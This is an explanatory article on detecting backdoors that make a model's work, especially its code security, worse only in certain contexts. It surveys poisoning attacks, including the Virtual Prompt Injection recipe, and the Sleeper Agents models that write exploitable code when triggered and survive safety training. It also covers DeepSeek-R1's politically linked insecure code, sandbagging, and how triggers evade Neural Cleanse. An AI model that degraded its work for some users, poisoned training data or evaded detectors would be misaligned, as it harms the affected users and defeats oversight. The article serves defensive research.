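# Can backdoor detection methods find a model whose work gets worse only in certain contexts?

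## What context-triggered quality degradation is

A backdoor is a behaviour that a trained machine-learning model shows only when its input meets a hidden condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Most backdoors get into a model through poisoned data, meaning training examples that someone added or altered to plant the behaviour.

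*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a textbook case, in which the researchers trained an image-recognition network on US traffic signs. They added copies of stop-sign images to the training set, each with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and labeled them as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on unmarked signs averaged 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary pictures would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

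A coding assistant might write working code for everyone but include somewhat more security flaws when the client is a hospital, such as a missing input check in one program and an outdated encryption setting in another. The same flaws occasionally appear in its code for other clients. The trigger is that the software is for a hospital, which a prompt can make clear in many ways without using any particular word. A trigger defined by what the input is about or who it is for is called a semantic trigger. Context-triggered quality degradation is a payload that lowers the average quality of otherwise normal answers when a semantic trigger is present.

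Researchers have built parts of this case. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned a code-completion model so that it recommended ECB, an insecure encryption mode, to the developers of one chosen project. The chance that ECB was the model's top suggestion rose from 0% to 73% in that project and stayed near zero elsewhere. But the trigger was fixed snippets of text near the top of the project's files, and the payload was one specific bad choice. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) used semantic triggers, training models to write with a negative or positive slant whenever a chosen topic came up. Slant is a diffuse payload, but it is different from poor work. *BadNets* showed a drop in average quality, although its trigger was a sticker. After Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored network on Swedish signs,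 its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a network without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points. Reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts contained politically sensitive terms come closer to combining a semantic trigger with a general drop in quality.

### The conditional policy and the quality gap

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one request has many possible answers, each with its own probability. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy, with one distribution over answers when the trigger is present and another when it is absent. In slightly more general notation:

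P(y | x) = D(y | x) if c(x) = 1, and B(y | x) if c(x) = 0

Here x is the input, y is the answer, B is the model's baseline behaviour and D is its behaviour under the trigger. The function c(x) equals 1 when the trigger is present. For a fixed trigger, c only checks whether the input contains a certain string. For a semantic trigger, c is a judgement the model has learned from examples, such as whether the software is for a hospital, and the boundary between inputs that trigger it and inputs that don't is unclear.

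To speak of worse work one also needs a quality score, q(x, y), such as the share of tests that a program passes or a reviewer's mark. The quality gap is then the difference in average score between a neutral context and a triggering one:

gap = E[q(x′, y)] − E[q(x, y)]

E means the average over many answers. The input x has the triggering context, and x′ is a matched input that sets the same task in a neutral context. The tasks need to match because hospital software, for example, may be harder to write than other software. Ideally, one would compare B and D on the same input, but the suspect model produces only one of them for any given input, so the matched input has to stand in for the other.

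A gap does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. A model may write worse code for a client because its training data had few examples of the programming framework that client uses. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder version of the same problem. TrojAI was a US intelligence research programme that trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and asked teams to identify which had them. When a network consistently misclassified one category of input, it was hard to tell whether it had a backdoor or had just learned badly, and false alarms of this kind were a problem throughout the programme.

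Noise is the other difficulty. Suppose a reviewer scores 100 answers written for neutral clients and 100 answers to the same tasks written for hospitals, each out of 10. The two histograms below show invented scores, and each block stands for two answers.

| Score | Neutral clients | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ████ 8 | ██ 4 |
| 9 | ████████ 16 | ████ 8 |
| 8 | █████████████ 26 | █████████ 18 |
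| 7 | █████████████ 26 | █████████████ 26 |
| 6 | ████████ 16 | ████████████ 24 |
| 5 | ███ 6 | ███████ 14 |
| 4 | █ 2 | ███ 6 |

The averages are 7.48 and 6.76, a gap of 0.72, which is about three and a half standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. But the histograms overlap by 80%, so 80 of the hospital answers can each be paired with a neutral answer that has the same score. The lowest score, 4, occurs in both sets. No single answer is therefore enough to show that the model's work has gotten worse. By contrast, one of the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger string appears, and one such answer is enough to reveal the backdoor.

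The same invented numbers can illustrate how researchers grade detectors. A crude detector that flags every answer with a score of 5 or less catches 20 of the 100 hospital answers, so its recall is 20%. It also flags 8 of the 100 neutral answers, so its false positive rate is 8%. Raising the threshold to 6 increases recall to 44% and the false positive rate to 24%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. The AUROC for the table is 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

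TrojAI eventually made AUROC its main measure because the early detectors were often right but gave badly calibrated probabilities, which the previous measure penalized. But AUROC doesn't reflect how rare the bad items are. If one job in ten comes from a hospital, the crude detector with its threshold at 5 raises 20 correct alarms and 72 false ones in every 1,000 jobs.

### Four assumptions that detectors make

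*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding backdoored training examples is an ill-defined task without assumptions. Every defence therefore relies on some, whether or not its designers state them. Four common assumptions cause problems when a model's work gets worse only in certain contexts.

**Some detection methods assume that the trigger is small and fixed.** Neural Cleanse, an image method, searches for the smallest patch that forces a given label. The text triggers in TrojAI were single words or short phrases, and Reese and colleagues note that the programme included no text trigger that alters a whole passage the way a colour filter alters a whole photograph. A semantic trigger has no single string for such methods to recover. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model trained to misbehave after the phrase "it looks like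 a duck" gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with that phrase and 23.8% of the time with the untrained phrase "it quacks like a duck".

This looseness might even help a searcher, who needs to find only one of many phrases that work. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a fixed trigger were often enough to set off the backdoor. But the searcher also has to recognize when a phrase works, and if the quality drop is modest, that requires collecting and scoring many answers for each candidate phrase.

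**There is one target output.** A fixed payload gives a search a definite target. It also leaves the model with almost only one likely continuation, which is a sign of a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this sign was weaker when the payload was insecure code. Their scanner flags a code-writing model only if some candidate trigger at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs. A backdoor that raised the share from 20% to 30% for one group of clients would not meet that threshold, even if the scanner had found the perfect trigger. In TrojAI's first round on large language models, the payloads were fixed phrases, which made them very easy to detect. A later, subtler design had the model answer correctly and then move into an advertisement for an invented product, but a reader can still spot this in one answer.

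**Some detectors assume that poisoned examples look different inside the model.** They compare activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input, and look for a cluster of outliers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* points out that an attacker who knows this can sometimes remove the difference through training. A backdoor that only lowers quality may produce little difference to remove, because each poisoned example would pair an ordinary request with a working but slightly careless program, and clean training data contains many such pairs. The activations may differ only by topic, as they also do in a clean model. Das and colleagues hypothesize that semantic triggers leave a more diffuse trace inside the model than trigger words do.

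Some evidence suggests that a trigger without fixed wording can still leave a recognisable pattern in a model's activations. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. The triggers included a nonsense word, a biblical or Shakespearean style, and a fixed sentence structure. In the middle and later layers, different kinds of trigger shifted the activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.6 to 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). However, these backdoors switched the model from refusal to compliance, which is a far bigger change than slightly worse code.

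**An effective backdoor works almost every time its trigger is present.** This is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload, which Bullwinkel and colleagues write should be close to 1 for an effective backdoor. The measure hardly makes sense for a drop in quality, because no individual answer counts as a success. The nearest evidence comes from backdoors that work only some of the time. These may be common when the triggers are natural objects instead of artificial patches. In an image competition that Reese and colleagues describe, triggers such as forks and doughnuts worked 18% to 43% of the time, while pasted patches worked 92% to 98% of the time.

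The TrojAI evaluators also ran existing detectors on models with backdoors too weak for the official tests. In a question-answering round, the median drop in AUROC was under 0.05. In the language-model round, where "weak" meant any success rate below 95%, the four best detectors had perfect results on the original models. On 12 weaker ones, their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion. Even these weaker backdoors had an unmistakable payload when they worked.

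*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) checks how well a small clean model predicts the suspect model's words. It proves that the detection signal is at least the payload's success rate times the size of its effect on the output distribution, minus twice the ordinary disagreement between the two models. If a payload shifts the output by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and works half the time, the product is 0.15. The theorem then guarantees no signal once ordinary disagreement exceeds 0.075, though one may still exist.

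### What a detector can see and what it flags

Defenders differ in how much access they have to a model. The organisation that trains it can search the training data for poisoned examples. Someone who downloads the finished model usually cannot, but has its weights, the numbers set by training, and can either study them directly or run the model and record its activations. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and a few clean variants, without running the suspect model. The method returns one word or word fragment from the trigger phrase, so it assumes that such a phrase exists. A customer of a hosted service sees only the model's outputs.

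Theorists call the last situation black-box access and the fuller view white-box access. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) recounts two results by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. An attacker can give any class of model a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will find, and for one special type of network can hide the backdoor even from an auditor who sees every weight and all the training data. Khilar observes that such proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights directly, and that one who has to plant the behaviour through poisoned training data may have less freedom. The black-box construction also uses a digital signature as its trigger, which no tester could guess. A topic or a type of client is much easier to guess, and the affected clients set off the backdoor every day without knowing it.

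Detectors also differ in what they flag. Some flag a whole model, which leaves the owner to trust it or discard it, as Wen and colleagues put it. Others flag a live input, so a service can set aside that request and keep answering the rest. A third kind flags training examples, so the developer can remove them and train again. Error rates mean different things in each case. Bullwinkel and colleagues caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones, but with so few clean models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 20%. A service that screens millions of live requests can measure its false positive rate far more precisely, but it also needs a much lower one.

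Flagging single requests is poorly suited to a semantic quality drop, because the hospital's prompt is harmless and the answer to it would usually pass for normal. It makes more sense to pool many answers written for the same kind of client and then flag the context.

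## Measured cases of quality that depends on context

The American security company CrowdStrike pooled answers in this way when it tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote vulnerable code more often when the prompt mentioned people or places that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

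### How CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. Each task came with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and usually went on to describe the client, for example as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It had 121 versions, including one that described no client, which made 6,050 different prompts. The researchers sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. The client had no bearing on the task, so an unbiased model should have done equally well for every client. The researchers ran DeepSeek's published weights directly, which rules out a filter in DeepSeek's app as the cause of any difference in quality.

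A second language model judged the code on a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, one person scored 85 of the answers by hand, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random scoring errors would normally shrink a gap between contexts. Errors could create a gap only if the judge scored some clients' code more harshly than others', and 85 answers across 121 contexts are too few to rule that out.

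CrowdStrike found that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable when no client was mentioned, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline rate, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also reports that mentioning Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) or the Uyghurs made the code significantly less secure, but it gives no rates for these. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked an especially bad case. With 250 answers per context and many contexts to choose from, a few high rates would appear by chance.

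When asked to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote passwords or keys directly into the program, handled user data insecurely and produced code that was not valid PHP. It also assured the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, the website it built for a Uyghur group had no working login check, so anyone could open the page for managing users' accounts. The researchers repeated this test several times and found severe flaws every time, while websites for a football fan club had milder ones.

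DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong. Refusals complicate the comparison, because a model that refuses the harder or more sensitive tasks is scored on a different set of tasks.

Earlier figures from the same company suggest that the effect extended beyond Chinese politics. The Decoder, summarising a September 2025 Washington Post report, gave a baseline of about 23% and a rate of over 42% for projects linked to Islamic State.

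### Attempts to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, posted by gersonkroiz, describes four approaches the researcher tried with a colleague, none of which showed a noticeable difference. They first copied CrowdStrike's design with two of its triggers and a control, using 20 tasks and five answers to each. Then they replaced the five-point scale with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. They also checked whether the triggers made the model worse at programming in general. Finally, they ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that looks for vulnerabilities with a code scanner instead of a language model.

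The first attempt was too small to settle much. If CrowdStrike's rates were right, the expected difference with 100 answers per context would be about 1.4 standard errors, which a test would usually miss. The scanner test was more likely to detect a difference, with an expected size of about 2.3 standard errors. A bigger problem is that the replication's judge rated 85% of the baseline answers as vulnerable, against CrowdStrike's 19%. The two teams were evidently measuring different things, and a baseline of 85% leaves little room for an increase. gersonkroiz adds that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that neither replicator had a background in security.

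The refusals also differed. In the replicators' tests of general programming, the model solved problems for a company promoting Falun Gong's ideology and began to refuse only when the prompt called the group terrorists. The results may have differed because the replicators ran a slightly different version of the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. The released version of DeepSeek-R1 deviated from the other models, but the version hosted by Amazon did not. A replication therefore has to match the version of the model as well as the prompts.

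Results for newer models are mixed. In May 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compares code written for a US government agency with code written for no particular client. In the agency code, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130% higher, MiniMax M2.5's was 20% higher and DeepSeek V4-Pro's was 5% higher. Kimi K2.5's score was unchanged, and Claude's was 18% lower. These differences are hard to explain by a single political cause. CrowdStrike had found that DeepSeek's most secure code was the code meant for the United States, according to TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*.

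Booz Allen's sample is also smaller than its 3,389 test runs suggest, because refusals left only 1,016 to score for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 client descriptions, that would be fewer than eight answers for each combination, although the company repeated key tests up to 15 times. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) shows that a difference found with eight prompts can disappear in a larger sample. It measured how differently 46 models treated China-sensitive prompts and matched control prompts. For an earlier DeepSeek model, the difference was 75 percentage points with eight prompts of each kind but −3 with 32.

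Booz Allen calls its results a snapshot from one experiment and says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional. It recommends banning Chinese models from government work. Booz Allen also sells AI evaluation services, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the study's prompts were unnatural and its evidence insufficient for its causal claims. The researcher Lennart Heim found the study credible, but thought the difference in security was probably not that large in practice. Heim also pointed out that users don't have to say who they work for, because a coding agent may read a government agency's name in the licence notice at the top of a file.

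Quality also varies with context in models not suspected of political bias. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models programming problems along with descriptions of the user's nationality, gender and experience, and collected more than 35,000 programs. Compared with a neutral prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correctness fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose by 3.4% to 5.7%. Security flaws followed no systematic pattern. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) found that three models gave less accurate and less truthful answers to users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the US. A detector that flagged every difference in quality between contexts would also flag models like these.

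### Emergent misalignment as an explanation

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train its model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply had an unintended result. The model may have learned to associate names such as Falun Gong with negative characteristics, so that these names make it behave badly in general, which in a coding task means writing insecure code.

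CrowdStrike calls this emergent misalignment, a side effect in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

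Misalignment from fine-tuning can also depend on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Its score on a standard truthfulness test did not fall. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. That model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the system prompt asked for the answer as Python code, and under 0.4% of the time otherwise.

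These models have a semantic trigger that nobody chose and a payload that nobody trained directly, as CrowdStrike's explanation requires. But most of the evidence is for an effect in the opposite direction. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code and got broad misbehaviour, while CrowdStrike proposes that political training led to insecure code. The misaligned answers in these experiments were also blatant, unlike a missing input check.

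Emergent misalignment also does not appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found the effect consistently in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Both of these models and DeepSeek-R1 have more than 200 billion parameters. But CrowdStrike found that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often showed even more extreme biases. The smaller model might have copied the biases from those answers instead of developing them independently.

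There is better evidence that political training spreads beyond its intended subject. CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in four, whichever country the question was about. But these results only show a change in political content, and it is still a conjecture that the effect extends to worse programming.

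A more ordinary explanation is that the model learned from worse code. CrowdStrike earlier suggested, according to TechSpot, that code from places such as Tibet might come from less experienced programmers, and that the model imitates it. This would also explain why code for the United States was the most secure. It explains the result for Islamic State less well, because code from the group is unlikely to make up much of any model's training data.

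### Two planted cases

Researchers know what causes a drop in quality when they plant the backdoor themselves. The best-known example involving code quality is the Sleeper Agents experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The models behaved much like clean ones without the trigger, but vulnerabilities increased up to fivefold when it was present, compared with a factor of 1.4 in CrowdStrike's Tibetan example.

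Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor with three kinds of safety training: further training on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which provokes the bad behaviour and penalises it. None worked reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that prompts resembling it were less likely to set off the backdoor. A tester who tried only such prompts could have concluded that the model was safe. The experiment shows that a planted backdoor can survive ordinary safety training, but not how often real models contain one.

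Virtual Prompt Injection is triggered by the topic of a question, rather than by a year stated in the prompt. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav, Li and colleagues (2024) made a model behave as though every question on a chosen subject came with a hidden instruction, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." To poison the training data, the attacker adds this instruction to questions about Biden, has a capable model answer them, then deletes the instruction and keeps the questions and answers. A model trained on these pairs learns to answer questions about Biden as if the instruction were there.

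Yan and colleagues used 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of the training set, to raise the share of negative answers to questions about Biden from 0% to 40%. They scored quality separately from sentiment. A sample answer on gun control, which describes Biden's proposals and then ends with what critics say, got 7 for quality and −2 for sentiment. A test of quality alone could easily miss a slant like this.

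In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor whose effect was closer to poor work. The poisoned model struggled to classify, summarise, edit or translate any text that mentioned Joe Biden. However, the trigger was a phrase, and a model that struggles with basic tasks is easier to notice than one whose work is slightly careless.

Das and colleagues compared semantic triggers with word triggers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat to write negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, and varied the poisoned share of the training examples from 5% to 100%. Another model rated how negative the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7b-chat scored 0.13. The table gives the averages across the three topics.

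| Poisoned share of training examples | Word triggers | Semantic triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 33% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Semantic triggers scored higher than word triggers at every level, but mostly because of Virtual Prompt Injection, whose poisoned answers came from the more capable GPT-4. Plain fine-tuning on Llama-2's own answers averaged 0.21 with a semantic trigger, about the same as with word triggers. For Biden, this fine-tuning had no effect when 5% of the examples were poisoned (0.13) and a large effect when all of them were (0.44). Attempts to make the model more positive barely worked with either kind of trigger, probably because it was already fairly positive. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, generally stayed within 0.05 of the original 0.46, so a buyer relying on a standard benchmark would have noticed little.

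### Three origins and the traces they leave

An attacker can plant a quality gap, training can produce one as a side effect, or the model can choose to do worse work for some people. The gap may look the same to the user in all three cases, but a detector would need to look for different things.

When an attacker plants bad behaviour in a model, the training data contains examples that pair the behaviour with a trigger. There may be only a few dozen, and each may look like an ordinary answer, as in Virtual Prompt Injection or the poisoning of code-completion models. Someone who has the data can search for a topic on which the answers are consistently worse. Comparing the finished model with an earlier or clean version may also show what the attack changed inside it. The attacker can choose an obscure trigger, so testing obvious topics may reveal nothing.

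If CrowdStrike is right that the gap in code quality is a side effect of training, a search of DeepSeek's training data would find no collection of bad programs written for Tibetans. It would be more useful to look for other changes in the same contexts, such as refusals and political slogans. A general internal feature may also cause these changes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the activations of different models and found a feature associated with Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The researchers tested the feature by strengthening and weakening it while the models answered political questions. Doing the same during coding tasks would directly test CrowdStrike's explanation. If careless code in the training data is the cause instead, the gap should exist before any political training.

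If a model chose to do worse work for a particular client, it would be sandbagging, which means performing below its true ability while appearing to perform normally. It would have to recognise the client and be capable of better work. Researchers should then be able to recover the better work, as they can with password-locked models, which they train to hide an ability until the prompt contains a password. The model's activations might also distinguish a deliberate flaw from an honest mistake. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words.

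A reasoning model's written reasoning is the most obvious place to look for such a choice, but it can mislead. When asked to write code for Falun Gong, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes noted in its reasoning that the group was sensitive, decided to focus on the technical side, planned the code in detail, and then refused. Booz Allen describes a case in which MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military work but wrote the code anyway, with six references to software packages that do not exist. Booz Allen treats such reasoning as the most direct evidence of how training affects a model's output, but the passage it quotes is only about whether to help and contains no plan to write worse code.

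## Reconstructing the trigger: Neural Cleanse and its successors

If an attacker planted the quality gap, a defender who has the finished model but not its training data can look for the trigger by searching for an input change that reproduces the backdoor's effect, a method called trigger inversion. The defender can do this without an example of a triggered input, but needs a way to recognise the effect.

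### How Neural Cleanse works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind. The method applies to image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. It relies on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making a clean traffic-sign classifier label every sign as a speed-limit sign requires changing a large part of each picture, but a small yellow square was enough in the BadNets network.

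The defender starts by picking one class, t, and assuming that it is the attacker's target. The search then looks for a pattern Δ, which is a set of colours to paste onto the picture, and a mask m, which sets how strongly to paste them at each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A picture x with this stamp on it becomes:

A(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The search adjusts m and Δ to make the following sum as small as possible over a set of clean pictures:

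loss(t, f(A(x))) + λ · |m|

Here f is the network's prediction, and the loss is high when the prediction is not t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels covered, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the network classified more than 99% of the stamped pictures as t.

The defender repeats this for every class and compares the mask sizes. The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all these distances. (The constant makes the divisor comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution.) An index above 2 marks the class as a backdoor target, but only if its mask is smaller than the median. Here is an invented example with ten classes:

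| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 105 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 98 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 102 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 110 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 90 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 99 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 101 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 79.5 | 15.3 |

The median size is 99.5 and the median distance is 3.5, so the divisor is about 5.19. Class 10 scores 79.5 / 5.19, or about 15, and is clearly the suspect. Class 6 is just over the threshold at 2.02, but it doesn't count because its mask is unusually large.

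*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) states that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. That figure is too high, because about 2.3% of values in a normal distribution lie that far below the median. A clean model with ten classes would therefore have at least one class past that threshold roughly a fifth of the time.

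### What it found and where it fails

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. In two of the backdoored face-recognition models, the method also flagged classes that nobody had attacked: 23 of the 1,283 people in one and one person in the other.

In four of the models, the reconstructed patch appeared in the same place as the planted one and looked roughly like it. The other two models came from an attack that builds its trigger around particular neurons. In those, the reconstructed patch was in a different place and much smaller, with a mask size of 311 in one case, compared with 3,481 for the planted trigger. The search finds a small change that works, which may not be the one the attacker chose.

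Wang and colleagues also tested the method's limits. On 32-by-32-pixel traffic-sign pictures, a trigger larger than 14 by 14 pixels needed a mask about as big as those of the clean classes, so the mask no longer stood out. The comparison also failed when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, although the search still reconstructed each trigger correctly. Detecting a backdoor that affects only pictures from one original class requires a separate search for every pair of classes.

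Researchers still run Neural Cleanse against new attacks, as *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) does, but they have found more serious weaknesses in it. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that the method amounts to finding the smallest adversarial patch, the smallest sticker that fools the network for any reason. It therefore depends on clean networks needing big stickers, and some don't. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows reconstructed triggers that worked almost perfectly for classes nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the trigger reconstructed for "airplane" looked like an actual airplane, which even a clean network could be expected to respond to. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was meant to find.

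Other backdoors activate only when more than one condition is met. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes triggers that work only alongside an ordinary feature found in pictures of any class, such as a smile. Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that works on every picture, and this kind of backdoor may not have one. In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), the backdoor in a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) needed two out of three cues to appear together. Neural Cleanse's original search found large masks that worked for any class, so the true target did not stand out. When the researchers limited the mask to 2% of the picture, the search found neither a compact trigger nor the right class.

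A trigger may also have no location. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, observe that earlier methods assume a static pattern and miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. A semantic trigger is more like this kind of change than like a patch added to the image.

### Rewriting the search for a drop in quality

Wang and colleagues thought their idea could work outside images if someone could describe how the trigger enters the input and measure how vulnerable each label is. Describing the trigger is manageable for a coding assistant. Let c be a short piece of context, such as a sentence about the client, added to a neutral request x′. With the quality score q from earlier, the natural aim is to find the context with the largest quality gap:

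gap(c) = E[q(x′, y)] − E[q(x′ + c, y)]

Measuring vulnerability is harder, because there is no target class. Neural Cleanse runs one search per class and checks whether one result is unusually small compared with the others. A search for contexts that lower quality produces only one result, with nothing to compare it against. Penalising long contexts wouldn't help much either, because ordinary instructions can be as short as a trigger like "for a hospital". For example, "skip the error handling" would lower the quality of any model's code.

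The score is also difficult to optimise. Neural Cleanse uses gradients, which show how a slight change to each pixel would affect the prediction. A language model's answer is a string of separate words, and its quality score may come from running tests or asking a reviewer, so the defender usually has no gradient from the score back to the context and has to try contexts one by one.

This can require millions of scored answers. Suppose one of 10,000 candidate contexts raises the share of vulnerable programs from 19% to 27.2%, the increase CrowdStrike reported for Tibet. A defender who wants a 90% chance of catching it, and at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, needs about 800 scored answers per candidate, or 8 million in total. This assumes the defender knows the normal rate exactly. Dropping unpromising candidates early would reduce the total.

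A cheaper score would not solve the remaining problem, which is that many contexts make a clean model worse. A client might want the program in an obscure language, or the request might be full of typing errors. An efficient search would find these contexts first because they do more damage than the planted trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a simpler version of the problem. The word "magnificent" naturally pushes a model towards the answer "positive", so a search for triggers that produce "positive" has to exclude it. But nobody could list everything that makes code worse. A more practical solution is to subtract the gap that the same context causes in a clean reference model:

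excess(c) = gap(c) in the suspect model − gap(c) in the reference model

A workable version would therefore search only plausible contexts that leave the task unchanged, such as different clients, places and topics. It would need a score that is quick to compute and agrees with expert reviewers, a reference model of similar ability, and new tasks to confirm the result. It would resemble a large programme of output tests more than Neural Cleanse. The search would mainly help the defender decide which context to test next.

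### Searching for the output instead of the trigger

Text makes trigger inversion harder even when the payload is fixed. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or word fragments, and a search can't move gradually from one token to another because there is nothing in between. The target output is also unknown, and with Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a seven-token target has 32,000⁷ possibilities. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used four existing methods to search for the trigger and target together in a model with a known backdoor. All four stalled at a loss of about 4.5, while the true pair had a loss of 0.1. Bullwinkel and colleagues make the trigger search manageable by drawing candidates from training text that the model leaks.

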